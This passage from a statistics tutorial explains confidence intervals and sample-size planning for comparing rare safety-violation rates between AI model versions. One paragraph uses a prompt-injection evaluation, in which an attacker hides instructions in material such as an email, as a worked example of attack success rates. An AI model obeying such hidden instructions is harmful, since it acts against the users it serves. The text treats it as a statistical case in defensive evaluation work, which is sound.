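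The recipe also leaves the interval almost symmetric around the observed difference. When both samples are the same size, adding one violation to each barely changes the difference between their rates. The interval gets longer at both ends, as it does with Yates's correction, although it mainly needs to be longer at one.

### Newcombe's interval

Newcombe's method starts with a separate Wilson interval for each version. The Wilson method tests whether a candidate rate p is compatible with the data, using the standard error that would apply if p were the true rate. As Mohammed explains, p then appears on both sides of the inequality, and squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the limits of the interval.

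For rare violations the algebra is short. With λ again as the expected number of violations, the values that the test does not reject satisfy (x − λ)² ≤ 1.96² · λ. Solving this for λ gives the limits

x + 1.92 ± 1.96 · √(x + 0.96).

For 12 violations the interval is 6.9 to 21.0, and for 4 violations it is 1.6 to 10.3. Both extend further above the count than below it because a larger expected count also varies more. The Wald interval for 4 violations is 0.1 to 7.9. The choice of interval matters much less when a rate is far from 0 and 1. In Anglin's example, a classifier finds 264 of 300 relevant texts. The Wald interval for its success rate is 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

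Wilson limits also always stay between 0% and 100%. Mythos 5.1 had one violation in 300 election prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 98.1% to 99.9% for its harmless rate. For a model with no violations on the same 300 prompts, the interval is 98.7% to 100%. The two intervals mostly overlap, but a reader could not tell this from a table that gives a margin of error for only one of the models.

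Newcombe combines the two Wilson intervals by asking how each limit of the difference could arise. The difference would be at its lowest if the new version's true rate were lower than observed and the old version's were higher. In Example A, the new version's lower limit is 2.4 below its count of 4, and the old version's upper limit is 9.0 above its count of 12. The method combines these distances in the same way as independent standard errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

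lower limit = −8 − √(2.4² + 9.0²) = −17.3.

For the upper limit, the new version's rate would have to be higher than observed and the old version's lower. The distances are 6.3 and 5.1:

upper limit = −8 + √(6.3² + 5.1²) = 0.1.

Unlike the earlier intervals, this one is clearly asymmetric. It extends 9.3 below the estimate and 8.1 above it. The method needs no special rule for zero counts, because the Wilson interval for a count of 0 runs from 0 to about 3.8 violations.

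The method is especially useful when the samples have different sizes. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Some requests triggered a safety classifier and went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Anthropic concluded that the success rates were comparable.

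The older model's rate is 1.3 per 10,000 lower than Fable 5.1's. The Wald interval for this difference is −15.1 to 12.6 per 10,000, but Newcombe's is −13.8 to 27.2. So the older model could be far more vulnerable than the Wald interval indicates, with an attack success rate several times Fable 5.1's. Even Newcombe's interval is probably too narrow, because the benchmark contains only 1,804 different attacks and so must repeat many of them. Anthropic's conclusion has other support, since attack success rates for the earlier Fable 5 were also similar with and without the older model (1.13% and 1.43%).

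Newcombe's method doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) calculated coverage for many pairs of true rates. Coverage was too low for at least 99.6% of pairs with the Wald interval, 48% to 59% with Newcombe's (the hybrid score interval), and 19% to 33% with Agresti and Caffo's. When violations are rare, the coverage of Newcombe's interval tends to be too high. At true rates of 2 and 1 per 1,000, Newcombe's interval and Agresti and Caffo's both have 99.6% coverage.

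### The score interval

The score interval applies Wilson's idea directly to the difference. Fagerland and colleagues credit the basic method to Mee and a slightly modified version to Miettinen and Nurminen. For each candidate value of the difference, the method

1. finds the pair of true rates that fits the data best among all pairs with exactly that difference;
2. calculates the standard error from those two rates;
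3. keeps the candidate in the interval if the observed difference is within 1.96 of these standard errors.

The first step requires solving a cubic equation in general, but with rare violations and equal samples a quadratic is enough. Suppose that the candidate is a fall of d violations per sample, and let μ be the new version's expected count, so that the old version's is μ + d. The best-fitting μ is the positive solution of

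2μ² + (2d − x_old − x_new) · μ − d · x_new = 0.

For a candidate fall of 17.4 per 10,000 in Example A, the solution is μ = 2.8, so the best-fitting expected counts are 2.8 for the new version and 20.2 for the old one. The standard error is √(2.8 + 20.2), or 4.8, rather than the Wald formula's 4. The observed fall of 8 is 9.4 smaller than the candidate, or 1.96 standard errors, so −17.4 is the lower limit. The same procedure gives an upper limit of −0.2.

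Miettinen and Nurminen's version also multiplies the test statistic by √(1 − 1/(n_old + n_new)). With 20,000 responses in total, this factor changes the statistic by 0.0025%, so the two versions are interchangeable here.

The table compares all five methods, with intervals given per 10,000 responses. The second column of intervals is for a variant of Example A in which the evaluator has ten times as much data on the old version (120 violations in 100,000 responses) but the observed rates are unchanged. The last column gives coverage for samples of 1,000 with true rates of 2 and 1 per 1,000.

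| Method | Example A | Ten times the old data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −15.8 to −0.2 | −12.5 to −3.5 | 86% |
| Yates | −16.8 to 0.8 | −13.0 to −3.0 | 99.7% |
| Agresti–Caffo | −16.3 to 0.3 | −12.0 to −2.2 | 99.6% |
| Newcombe | −17.3 to 0.1 | −11.4 to −1.4 | 99.6% |
| Score | −17.4 to −0.2 | −11.5 to −1.5 | 96.9% |

In Example A, the Wald and score intervals have the same upper limit to one decimal place because the sample sizes are equal, so the agreement is not evidence for the Wald interval. The upper limit is close to zero, so the score method is testing whether the two rates are nearly equal. Under that hypothesis, the best-fitting expected counts are about 8 and 8, which have the same total as the observed counts of 12 and 4. The two standard errors are therefore almost identical.

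The agreement disappears when the old version has ten times as much data. If the rates were equal, the best estimate of the common rate would be 124 violations in 110,000 responses, or 11.3 per 10,000. At that rate, the new version's count would vary much more than the Wald formula implies, because the formula uses the new version's observed rate of 4 per 10,000. The upper limit for the change is −3.5 per 10,000 with the Wald interval and −1.5 with the score interval. Both intervals exclude zero, but the Wald interval greatly overstates the smallest improvement compatible with the data.

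In the last column, the score interval has the coverage closest to 95% of the five methods. Its misses are also fairly balanced, with 1.1% of intervals entirely above the true difference and 2.0% entirely below. It is still an approximation, and Fagerland and colleagues found that its coverage can fall somewhat short when a rate is close to 0.

Newcombe's interval includes zero in Example A but the score interval does not, because they use different rates to calculate the standard error at the upper limit. Newcombe's method uses the Wilson limits, 10.3 for the new version and 6.9 for the old one. The new version's rate is therefore 3.4 higher, which doesn't correspond to a difference near zero. The two rates sum to 17.2, compared with 15.9 for the score method, so the standard error is slightly larger and the upper limit moves from −0.2 to 0.1.

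Mohammed proposes a more cautious version of the score interval. For each candidate difference, it uses the pair of rates with the largest variance instead of the best-fitting pair. Coverage then never falls below 95%, as far as the normal approximation holds. The interval depends only on the difference between the observed rates, not on how small they are. For Example A it therefore allows for rates close to 50%, where the variance is largest, and runs from about −147 to 131 per 10,000. This is too wide to be useful for rare violations, and Mohammed acknowledges that the method over-covers when both rates are extreme.

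All these intervals assume independent samples. If both versions answered the same prompts and the evaluator knows how many prompts both failed, a paired interval is more appropriate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett-Price interval for pass-or-fail results, after tests in which its coverage never fell below 90%. Another method gave shorter intervals, but its coverage fell as low as 80%.

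Bonett and Price's method adds 1 to each of the two discordant counts (prompts that only the old version failed and prompts that only the new version failed) and then applies a Wald formula. If both versions failed on 3 prompts in Example A, the discordant counts are 9 and 1, and the interval is −14.8 to −1.2 per 10,000. If they failed on none of the same prompts, the interval is −16.3 to 0.3, the same as Agresti and Caffo's.

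## The exact conditional interval for the ratio

Every interval for the difference depends on the overall level of the two rates, which is unknown. An interval for the ratio can avoid this problem by ignoring the harmless responses and using only which version each violation came from. In Example A, 4 of the 16 violations came from the new version. If the two versions had the same rate, each violation would be equally likely to come from either one, whether that rate was 8 per 10,000 or 8 per million.

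*A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) traces the conditional test to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski, who applied it to weed seeds in sacks of clover. For example, a buyer might find no weed seeds in a sample taken before shipping and three in an equal sample taken on arrival. If the sack had not changed, all three seeds would be in the second sample with probability 1/8. Doubling this to allow for the opposite result gives a p-value of 0.25. In 1952 Chapman turned the test into a confidence interval for the ratio.

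### From the share to the ratio

Let λ_old = n_old · p_old and λ_new = n_new · p_new be the expected numbers of violations. Under the Poisson approximation, the probability of a violations in the old version and b in the new one is

[e^(−λ_old) · λ_old^a / a!] · [e^(−λ_new) · λ_new^b / b!].

Write m = a + b for the total and S = λ_new / (λ_old + λ_new) for the share of violations expected to come from the new version. Multiplying and dividing by m! and by (λ_old + λ_new)^m turns the same probability into

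[e^(−(λ_old + λ_new)) · (λ_old + λ_new)^m / m!] · [m! / (a! b!) · S^b · (1 − S)^a].

The first bracket is the Poisson probability of m violations in total. The second is a binomial probability: given m violations, each one comes from the new version with probability S. Dividing the top and bottom of S by p_old leaves only the sample sizes and the rate ratio R:

S = n_new · R / (n_new · R + n_old).

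The overall rate no longer appears. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) uses this factorisation to compare counts in particle physics, where the same problem arises.

With equal samples, S is R / (1 + R). A ratio of 1 means a share of one half, and a ratio of one third means a share of one quarter. Solving for R gives the conversion in the other direction,

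R = (n_old / n_new) · S / (1 − S),

so any interval for S becomes an interval for R by converting its two limits.

The method treats the total as fixed, although a repeat of the evaluation would produce a different total. The usual defence is that the total contains almost no information about the change, an argument that Fay and Hunsberger (2019) attribute to Yates in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*. A total of 16 rather than 160 makes the comparison less precise, but it doesn't indicate which version is better.

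### Clopper and Pearson's limits

The standard exact interval for a binomial probability dates from 1934 and is named after Clopper and Pearson. Its lower limit is the share at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, has probability 2.5%. Its upper limit is the share at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, has probability 2.5%. For Example A the two equations are

P(4 or more of 16 | S_lower) = 0.025 and P(4 or fewer of 16 | S_upper) = 0.025.

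Solving them numerically gives limits of 0.073 and 0.524. Converting these to rate ratios gives 0.073/0.927 = 0.078 and 0.524/0.476 = 1.10. The interval therefore runs from a 92% fall in the rate to a 10% rise. The matching p-value for "no change" is 0.077, as given earlier for the unpaired test.

The same method works for samples of unequal size. Suppose again that the evaluator has ten times as much data on the old version, with 120 violations in 100,000 responses. The new version accounts for 4 of 124 violations, and the limits for its share are 0.0089 and 0.0805. The factor n_old/n_new is 10, so the interval for the ratio is 0.089 to 0.88. It excludes 1, unlike the interval from the original data. But even unlimited data on the old version would only narrow the interval to between 0.09 and 0.85, because the new version has only 4 violations.

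The interval is much narrower with larger counts. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra received 34 of the 107 flags, and the exact interval for the ratio is 0.30 to 0.71 if the two runs can be treated as independent.

Software can give a p-value that contradicts its own interval. *exactci* (Fay, 2026), the documentation for a package that fixes this, compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000. The standard function in the statistical language R gives a p-value of 0.042, but its 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.024 to 1.05, which includes 1. The interval comes from the method above, whereas the p-value adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. Doubling the smaller tail probability gives a p-value of 0.061, which agrees with the interval.

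With equal samples the two definitions give the same p-value, because the binomial distribution at a share of one half is symmetric. With unequal samples an evaluator has to choose one. Fay and Hunsberger recommend the doubled p-value because it limits the error separately in each direction. A developer usually wants to claim that a version got better, not merely that it changed, and the doubled p-value supports that claim.

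### Why the interval is wide

The interval's coverage is usually above the guaranteed 95% because violations come in whole numbers. With 16 violations across two equal samples, a count of 4 in the new version gives a p-value of 0.077, and a count of 3 gives 0.021. A method that may wrongly exclude "no change" at most 5% of the time can therefore exclude it only when either version has 3 or fewer violations, which happens just 2.1% of the time if the rates are equal.

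The table shows where the line falls for other totals, again with equal samples.

| Total violations | Interval excludes 1 if the lower count is at most | Chance of this if the rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (never) | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 3 | 2.1% |
| 17 | 4 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 17 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 39 | 3.5% |

With one more violation in the old version, the counts in Example A would be 13 and 4, and the interval would just exclude 1. With 5 violations in total, as in Example B, no split gives an interval that excludes 1, because even 5 against 0 has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625.

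A second reason for the extra coverage is that the method limits errors at each end to 2.5% and can't transfer any unused allowance to the other end. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) shows that for shares close enough to 0 or 1, errors at one end are impossible, so a nominal 95% interval has at least 97.5% coverage. With 5 or fewer violations in total, this is true for every share.

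### The mid-P version

Randomisation would bring coverage down to exactly 95%. The evaluator would add a random fraction to the count and calculate the interval from the result. But two evaluators with the same data would get different intervals, so hardly anyone does this. In 1961 Lancaster suggested a non-random compromise, the mid-P value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It equals the average of the p-values that randomisation would produce.

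At a share of one half, the probability of 3 or fewer violations out of 16 is 0.0106, and the probability of exactly 4 is 0.0278. The ordinary one-sided p-value is their sum, 0.0384. The mid-P value includes only half the probability of exactly 4, so it is 0.0106 + 0.0139 = 0.0245, and doubling it gives a two-sided value of 0.049. Applying the same halving in Clopper and Pearson's two equations gives limits of 0.093 and 0.996 for the ratio, so the interval now excludes 1, but only by 0.004.

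The mid-P interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. If the rates are equal and the total is 16, it contains the true ratio only 92.3% of the time. But the total varies between samples, and coverage above 95% at some totals offsets the shortfall at others. If each version has an expected count of 8, the average coverage over all possible totals is 95.4% for the mid-P interval and 97.2% for the exact one.

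The mid-P intervals also did very well by this average when Cousins and colleagues calculated coverage over many pairs of Poisson means. They closely resembled intervals that Cousins had built earlier, with much more computation, to guarantee coverage when the total varies. A similar result holds for tests. Fay and Hunsberger describe a calculation by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff that covered 3,125 combinations of sample size and rate, all with equal rates in the two groups. The error rate of the 5% mid-P test was at or below 5% in about 90% to 95% of them.

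The mid-P interval is therefore a reasonable default for an evaluator who wants coverage close to 95% on average. Whether a safety comparison needs the exact interval's guarantee of at least 95% coverage is disputed (see the section on choosing an interval).

### Fisher's exact test and the Cornfield interval

Fisher's exact test also fixes the total number of violations, but it doesn't use the Poisson approximation. Starting from two binomials instead, the probability that x of the m violations come from the new version is proportional to

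[n_new choose x] · [n_old choose m − x] · ψ^x,

where "n choose x" is the number of ways to pick x responses out of n. The only unknown here is ψ, the odds ratio:

ψ = [p_new / (1 − p_new)] ÷ [p_old / (1 − p_old)].

Fisher's test sets ψ to 1. The endpoints of the Cornfield interval, from 1956, are the values of ψ at which each tail has probability 2.5%, the same approach Clopper and Pearson used for a single share.

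For two binomials, this kind of exact conditional interval exists only for the odds ratio. Fagerland and colleagues note that fixing the total does not remove the unknown rate from the difference or the ratio of the two probabilities. The interval for the rate ratio is therefore only as exact as the Poisson approximation.

This hardly matters when violations are rare. When x is tiny compared with n_new, "n_new choose x" is nearly n_new^x / x!, and the formula above becomes the binomial distribution for the share, with ψ in place of R. In Example A the odds ratio is (4/9,996) ÷ (12/9,988) = 0.3331, which is 0.08% below the rate ratio of 0.3333. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0767, and the binomial share gives 0.0768.

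When both rates are small, the exact interval for the rate ratio is also close to the conditional interval for the odds ratio. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) gives an example with 2 events in 17,877 and 9 in 16,674, or about 1 and 5 in 10,000. The interval is 0.02179 to 1.00139 for the rate ratio and 0.02178 to 1.00121 for the odds ratio. An evaluator whose software offers only Fisher's test can therefore use the test's interval for the odds ratio as an interval for the rate ratio.

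The odds ratio does not approximate the rate ratio well when events are common. In the epinephrine trial, with 7 and 1 survivors in groups of 34, the ratio of the survival rates is 7.0, but the odds ratio is 8.6. The Cornfield interval runs from 0.97 to 397, and its mid-P version from 1.19 to 200. So an evaluator who uses difficult prompts, on which a fifth of responses may be violations, should not read an odds ratio as a rate ratio.

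Fay and Hunsberger also describe a "melded" interval, which agrees with Fisher's test and works for the ratio or the difference. It treats each version's exact limits as if they described a probability distribution for its rate. In the Poisson case, a count of x gives a gamma distribution with shape x for the lower limit on the rate and x + 1 for the upper limit. The lower limit for the difference combines a low new rate with a high old rate, and the upper limit does the reverse.

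Melding reproduces the limits of 0.078 and 1.10 for the ratio and gives −17.6 to 0.8 per 10,000 for the difference in Example A. It avoids conflicting results when both measures are reported, because the melded interval for the difference includes 0 exactly when the one for the ratio includes 1. Calculations and simulations support the method's coverage guarantee, but Fay and Hunsberger say that a rigorous proof is still missing.

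### Exact intervals that let the total vary

Exact unconditional methods consider every pair of counts that could occur, instead of fixing the total. The probability of each pair then depends on the unknown overall rate, so these methods assume the worst case. For each candidate ratio, they calculate the p-value at every possible overall rate and exclude the ratio only if the largest p-value is below the threshold.

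In Example A, an exact unconditional test rejects "no change" at the 5% level, while the exact conditional test, with a p-value of 0.077, does not. The unconditional test measures the evidence by the gap between the counts divided by the square root of their total, which is 8/√16 = 2. If both versions had a true rate of 8 per 10,000, the best estimate of a common rate, a value of 2 or more in either direction would have probability 0.046. Across all possible common rates, that probability is at most about 0.047.

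The conditional interval is wide partly because fixing the total at 16 leaves only 17 possible outcomes, and the p-value jumps from 0.021 to 0.077 between two neighboring outcomes. When the total can vary, there are far more possible pairs of counts, and the p-values are much closer together. The guarantee alone doesn't explain the width, because both tests keep their error rate at or below 5%.

The same effect explains why Fisher's test gives a higher p-value for the epinephrine trial (0.054) than the exact unconditional test (0.028) or the mid-P test (0.030). Fay and Hunsberger recommend the mid-P test as a good approximation to the more powerful unconditional tests when a strict guarantee isn't vital. The mid-P test is also much easier to calculate.

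Two unconditional intervals are in common use. Chan and Zhang's interval uses two one-sided tests, each with a 2.5% error rate. Agresti and Min's uses a single two-sided test with a 5% error rate, which can be split unevenly between the two ends. With 10 observations in each group and a true ratio of 2, Agresti and Min found that their interval was 14% to 20% shorter on a logarithmic scale. The advantage varies. With groups of 15 and 5, Fagerland and colleagues found that both intervals had an average coverage of almost 99%. For the epinephrine trial, Chan and Zhang's interval for the ratio of survival rates is 1.22 to 181, and Agresti and Min's is 1.15 to 89.

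The upper limit of Chan and Zhang's interval for the ratio is also a valid 97.5% bound by itself, so a developer can claim with that confidence that the violation rate fell by at least a certain proportion. Agresti and Min's shorter interval doesn't guarantee this, because all 5% of its error could be at the upper end. Agresti and Min suggest calculating a one-sided bound instead when only one direction matters.

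Taking the worst case can also make the result depend on implausible rates. In an example from *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018), the unconditional p-value over all common rates is 0.082. Restricting the search to a 99.99% confidence interval for the common rate, and adding 0.0001 to the p-value to account for the restriction, reduces it to 0.0499. This method, proposed by Berger and Boos, keeps the guarantee, but its results depend on the confidence level of that interval, so an evaluator should fix the level before seeing the data.

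The main practical objection to unconditional intervals is the amount of computation they need. Two samples of 10,000 responses allow about 100 million pairs of counts. The computer must find which pairs are at least as extreme as the observed one, add up their probabilities at many overall rates, and repeat this for each candidate ratio until it finds the interval's limits. The conditional interval needs only a binomial distribution with 16 trials. Lydersen lists computation as the only disadvantage of exact unconditional tests in moderate and large samples.

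Berger and Boos's restriction greatly reduces computation when violations are rare. In Example A, a 99.9999% interval for the common rate excludes any rate that would produce more than about 50 violations in total. Nearly all of the 100 million pairs then have negligible probability, so the program can skip them.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson avoid the search by calculating the p-value only at the estimated common rate, which gives the 0.046 above for Example A. In their calculations, the test's error rate seldom exceeded the nominal level, and then only by a negligible amount. For the clover seeds, with counts of 0 and 3, the p-value falls from 0.25 to 0.088, which shows how little power an exact conditional test has with three events.

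### Planning the sample

The share also makes it easy to plan an evaluation. The power of a comparison is the probability that it will exclude "no change" if the true change has a given size. Suppose that the samples are equal and the true ratio would make the new version's share S. With m violations, the observed share has a standard deviation of ½/√m if nothing has changed and √(S(1 − S)/m) if the change is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the distance between ½ and S has to be 1.96 of the first plus 0.84 of the second. Solving for m gives

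m = [(1.96 · ½ + 0.84 · √(S(1 − S))) / (½ − S)]².

If the violation rate halves, S is 1/3 and m is about 68. If the old rate is 1 per 1,000, the two versions together produce 1.5 violations for every 1,000 responses from each, so the evaluator needs about 45,000 responses per version. If the rate instead falls tenfold, S is 1/11 and m is about 9, so the evaluator needs about 8,200 responses per version.

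These figures are slightly too low for the exact interval, because the formula ignores the jumps in the p-value and the variation in the total. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson give a formula for the actual power, which adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that lead to rejection. To detect a halving of the rate, 45,000 responses per version give about 75% power, and about 50,000 are needed for 80%.

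For a tenfold fall, the gap is larger. With 8,200 responses per version, the exact interval excludes 1 only 62% of the time, and the mid-P interval 73%. The two versions together produce 9 violations on average, but 8 or fewer in 45% of samples. With 8 violations, the exact interval can exclude 1 only if the new version has none, which happens in 47% of such samples. The evaluator needs about 11,000 responses per version for 80% power with the exact interval.

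One way around this is to fix the number of violations instead of the number of responses. The evaluator samples both versions at the same pace and stops at the ninth violation in total. Each violation still comes from the new version with probability S, so the conditional interval remains valid. The power is then 81%, and the evaluator needs about 8,200 responses per version on average. The stopping rule must depend only on the total number of violations, because the interval is no longer guaranteed to be valid if the evaluator stops when the difference between the versions looks convincing.

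The same calculation shows that Example A was too small for its purpose. If the true rates are 12 and 4 per 10,000, an exact comparison with 10,000 responses per version excludes a ratio of 1 (no change) only 43% of the time, so it is not surprising that Example A failed to exclude it. Reaching 80% power would take about 21,000 responses per version.

False positives from the grader further increase the number of responses needed. Suppose the true rate falls from 10 to 5 per 10,000, but the grader also marks 5 harmless responses in every 10,000. The observed rates are then 15 and 10, the new version's share is 0.4 instead of 0.33, and the formula gives 194 violations instead of 68. The number of responses per version rises from about 45,000 to about 78,000. Reading the marked responses by hand to remove the false positives may well take less work than collecting the extra responses.

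### When direct sampling becomes impracticable

The number of violations needed depends on the size of the change, not on how rare violations are. The number of responses needed is therefore inversely proportional to the old rate. The table gives the number of responses needed per version for 80% power with the exact interval.

| Old violation rate | To detect a halving | To detect a tenfold fall |
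|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 million | 11 million |

The budget for generating and grading responses limits which changes an evaluator can detect. With 200,000 responses per version, an evaluator can reliably detect a halving of the violation rate only if the old rate is at least 1 in 4,000. Detecting a halving from OpenAI's stated limit of 1 in 200,000 messages would take about 10 million responses per version.

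Grader errors may become the limiting factor even sooner. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a grader that wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless responses as violations produces about ten false positives for every real violation, so most of the work is checking them.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and studies indirect ways to estimate them. One of these, multilevel splitting, breaks a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For instance, a probability of 1 in a million is the product of six steps, each with probability 1 in 10. At each step the program keeps the cases closest to the rare event, copies them, and varies the copies slightly before continuing.

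Parulekar and Liu apply this to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes from a prompt. Their program starts from a statistical model of typical activations and moves step by step towards those that would produce a particular output. They also test an older method, which splits activations into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. The older method was less biased in transformers with 1 and 4 layers, and the two methods were nearly tied with 2 layers. The older method also often scored better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

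These experiments differ greatly from a comparison of two versions of a deployed model. The transformers were small, and the rare event was a single word or word fragment becoming the model's top choice for the next output, whereas a violation is usually a property of a whole response, as judged by a grader. The estimates also depend on how well the statistical model fits the activations, and the fit could differ between versions, which would bias the ratio. Since the methods don't produce a count of independent violations, the conditional interval can't be used with them.

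## Katz log and Koopman intervals for the ratio

The exact conditional interval guarantees its coverage, but is longer as a result. Two common approximate intervals lack this guarantee and are designed to have coverage close to 95%. Katz and three colleagues published one in 1978, and Koopman published the other in 1984. In Example A, Katz's interval for the ratio runs from 0.108 to 1.03, which includes 1 ("no change"), while Koopman's runs from 0.113 to 0.980, which excludes it.

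### Why Katz takes the logarithm

The simplest interval for a ratio extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed value. *Confidence intervals for the ratio of binomial and multinomial proportions*, the documentation for the R package asbio, lists this as Noether's method. When violations are rare, the standard error of the ratio is the ratio times √(1/x_new + 1/x_old). In Example A this gives 0.33 ± 0.38, or −0.04 to 0.71, although a ratio of two rates can't be negative.

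The result also depends on which version's rate is the numerator. If the evaluator divides the old rate by the new one, the ratio is 3 and the interval is −0.39 to 6.39. This interval includes 1, although the first interval, calculated from the same counts, excludes it. *Basic contrasts (single stratum)*, the guide to another R package, ratesci, states that swapping the two groups should turn each limit into its reciprocal, and these intervals break that rule.

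Intervals for the logarithm of the ratio satisfy the rule, because log(1/R) = −log R. A fall to one third and a threefold rise are equally far from "no change", at −1.10 and 1.10. The logarithm can be any real number, and converting it back always gives a positive ratio. Taking the logarithm also turns the ratio into a difference, log(new rate) − log(old rate), so the variances of the two terms add.

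The variance of each part comes from the delta method, which replaces a curve by its tangent line. Let X be a count with mean λ. Close to λ, the logarithm has slope 1/λ, so

log X ≈ log λ + (X − λ)/λ.

A Poisson count has variance λ. Dividing X by λ divides the variance by λ², so log X has variance of about λ/λ² = 1/λ. Estimating λ by the observed count gives 1/x. For a binomial count the same steps give 1/x − 1/n. The standard error of the log ratio is therefore

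SE = √(1/x_new + 1/x_old − 1/n_new − 1/n_old).

For Example A the calculation goes as follows:

1. The log ratio is log(4/12) = −1.099.
2. The standard error is √(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.577. The two terms of 1/10,000 change only the fourth decimal.
3. The limits for the log ratio are −1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or −2.230 and 0.033.
4. Converting back gives e^(−2.230) = 0.108 and e^(0.033) = 1.03.

The standard error is 1/√3, where 3 is the effective count that OpenAI's formula gives for 12 and 4.

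The tangent line is a good substitute for the logarithm only if the count stays close to its mean. A count with a mean of 100 rarely strays by more than a fifth. A count with a mean of 4 is often 2 or 7, and the logarithm bends noticeably over that range. At a count of 0 the logarithm doesn't exist, so Katz's method has no answer for Example B. (The adjusted log interval, which adds half a violation to each count, comes up in the section on zero counts.)

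Bailey (1987), in *Confidence Limits to the Risk Ratio*, proposed transforming the ratio with a power instead of a logarithm. The cube-root form that asbio lists gives an interval of 0.092 to 0.960 for Example A.

### Koopman's interval

Koopman's method is the ratio version of the score interval for the difference. It tests each candidate ratio R with Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the true ratio were R.

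The expected counts come from the two best-fitting rates whose ratio is exactly R. The restricted estimate for the new version is

p̃_new = [B − √(B² − 4R(n_new + n_old)(x_new + x_old))] / [2(n_new + n_old)],

with B = R(n_new + x_old) + x_new + n_old, and the estimate for the old version is p̃_new / R. The test statistic is then

X²(R) = (x_new − n_new·p̃_new)² / [n_new·p̃_new(1 − p̃_new)] · {1 + n_new(R − p̃_new) / [n_old(1 − p̃_new)]}.

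The limits of the interval are the two values of R at which X²(R) = 3.84, which is 1.96².

Rare violations and equal samples make this much simpler. The best-fitting expected counts then add up to the observed total and have the ratio R, so they are (x_new + x_old)/(1 + R) for the old version and R times that for the new one. Substituting them into Pearson's statistic reduces the equation to

(x_new − R·x_old)² = 3.84 · R · (x_new + x_old).

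For Example A, the equation is (4 − 12R)² = 61.44R, or 144R² − 157.44R + 16 = 0. Its solutions, 0.113 and 0.980, are the limits of the interval. At the lower limit, the best-fitting expected counts are 14.4 and 1.6. At R = 1, both are 8, and the statistic is (4 − 12)²/16 = 4. Since 4 is above 3.84, the interval excludes 1.

Software usually finds the limits of the full binomial version by trial and error. *Confidence Limits for the Ratio of Two Binomial Proportions* (Nam, 1995) derives an explicit formula, which Fagerland and colleagues call rather elaborate and don't print. An evaluator with rare violations doesn't need that formula, because the quadratic above gives the same limits to within rounding.

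In 1985, Miettinen and Nurminen published almost the same interval as Koopman's. It adds only the sample-size factor that they also use for the difference between rates, and that factor has a negligible effect here.

### The same intervals for the new version's share

At low rates, both methods are standard intervals for the new version's share of all violations, which is also the basis of the exact conditional interval. With equal sample sizes, the share S and the ratio R satisfy R = S/(1 − S), so log R is the log-odds of the share. Katz's interval is a Wald interval for those log-odds. If s is the observed share and m is the total number of violations, the usual standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(m·s(1 − s)). For a share of one quarter and 16 violations, it is 1/√3, as before.

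Koopman's interval is a Wilson interval for the share, converted to a ratio. For 4 out of 16, Wilson's method gives limits of 0.102 and 0.495, which convert to 0.102/0.898 = 0.113 and 0.495/0.505 = 0.980. The equivalence also holds for unequal samples if the conversion includes the factor n_old/n_new. Li, Tang and Wong (2013), in *Confidence intervals for ratio of two Poisson rates*, credit a 2004 paper by Tang and Ng with noticing that, of three established intervals, one was a converted Wilson interval and another was the Wald interval from a log-linear model.

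If nothing had changed in Example A, the true share would be one half. The two methods disagree about "no change" because they measure the observed share's distance from one half differently. Koopman's method measures it in the share itself. The observed share of one quarter is 0.25 too low, and the standard error at a true share of one half is ½/√16 = 0.125, so the distance is 2.00 standard errors (p = 0.046). Katz's method measures the distance in log-odds and takes the standard error at the observed share, which gives 1.099/0.577, or 1.90 standard errors (p = 0.057). The cut-off of 1.96 lies between the two distances.

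This is not a quirk of these particular counts. At low rates, when both versions have violations, Koopman's interval always lies inside Katz's. Both are centred on the observed log ratio. Katz's extends 1.96·SE to either side, and Koopman's extends

2 · sinh⁻¹(1.96·SE/2),

where sinh⁻¹ is the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that grows more slowly than its argument. For Example A the two distances are 1.132 and 1.079. Koopman's interval can therefore exclude "no change" when Katz's includes it, but never the reverse.

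The two intervals disagree in the same way for the epinephrine trial, even though survival there is far from rare. Katz's interval for the ratio of survival rates runs from 0.91 to 54, so it includes 1. Koopman's interval excludes 1 because it always agrees with Pearson's test, which gives a p-value of 0.024.

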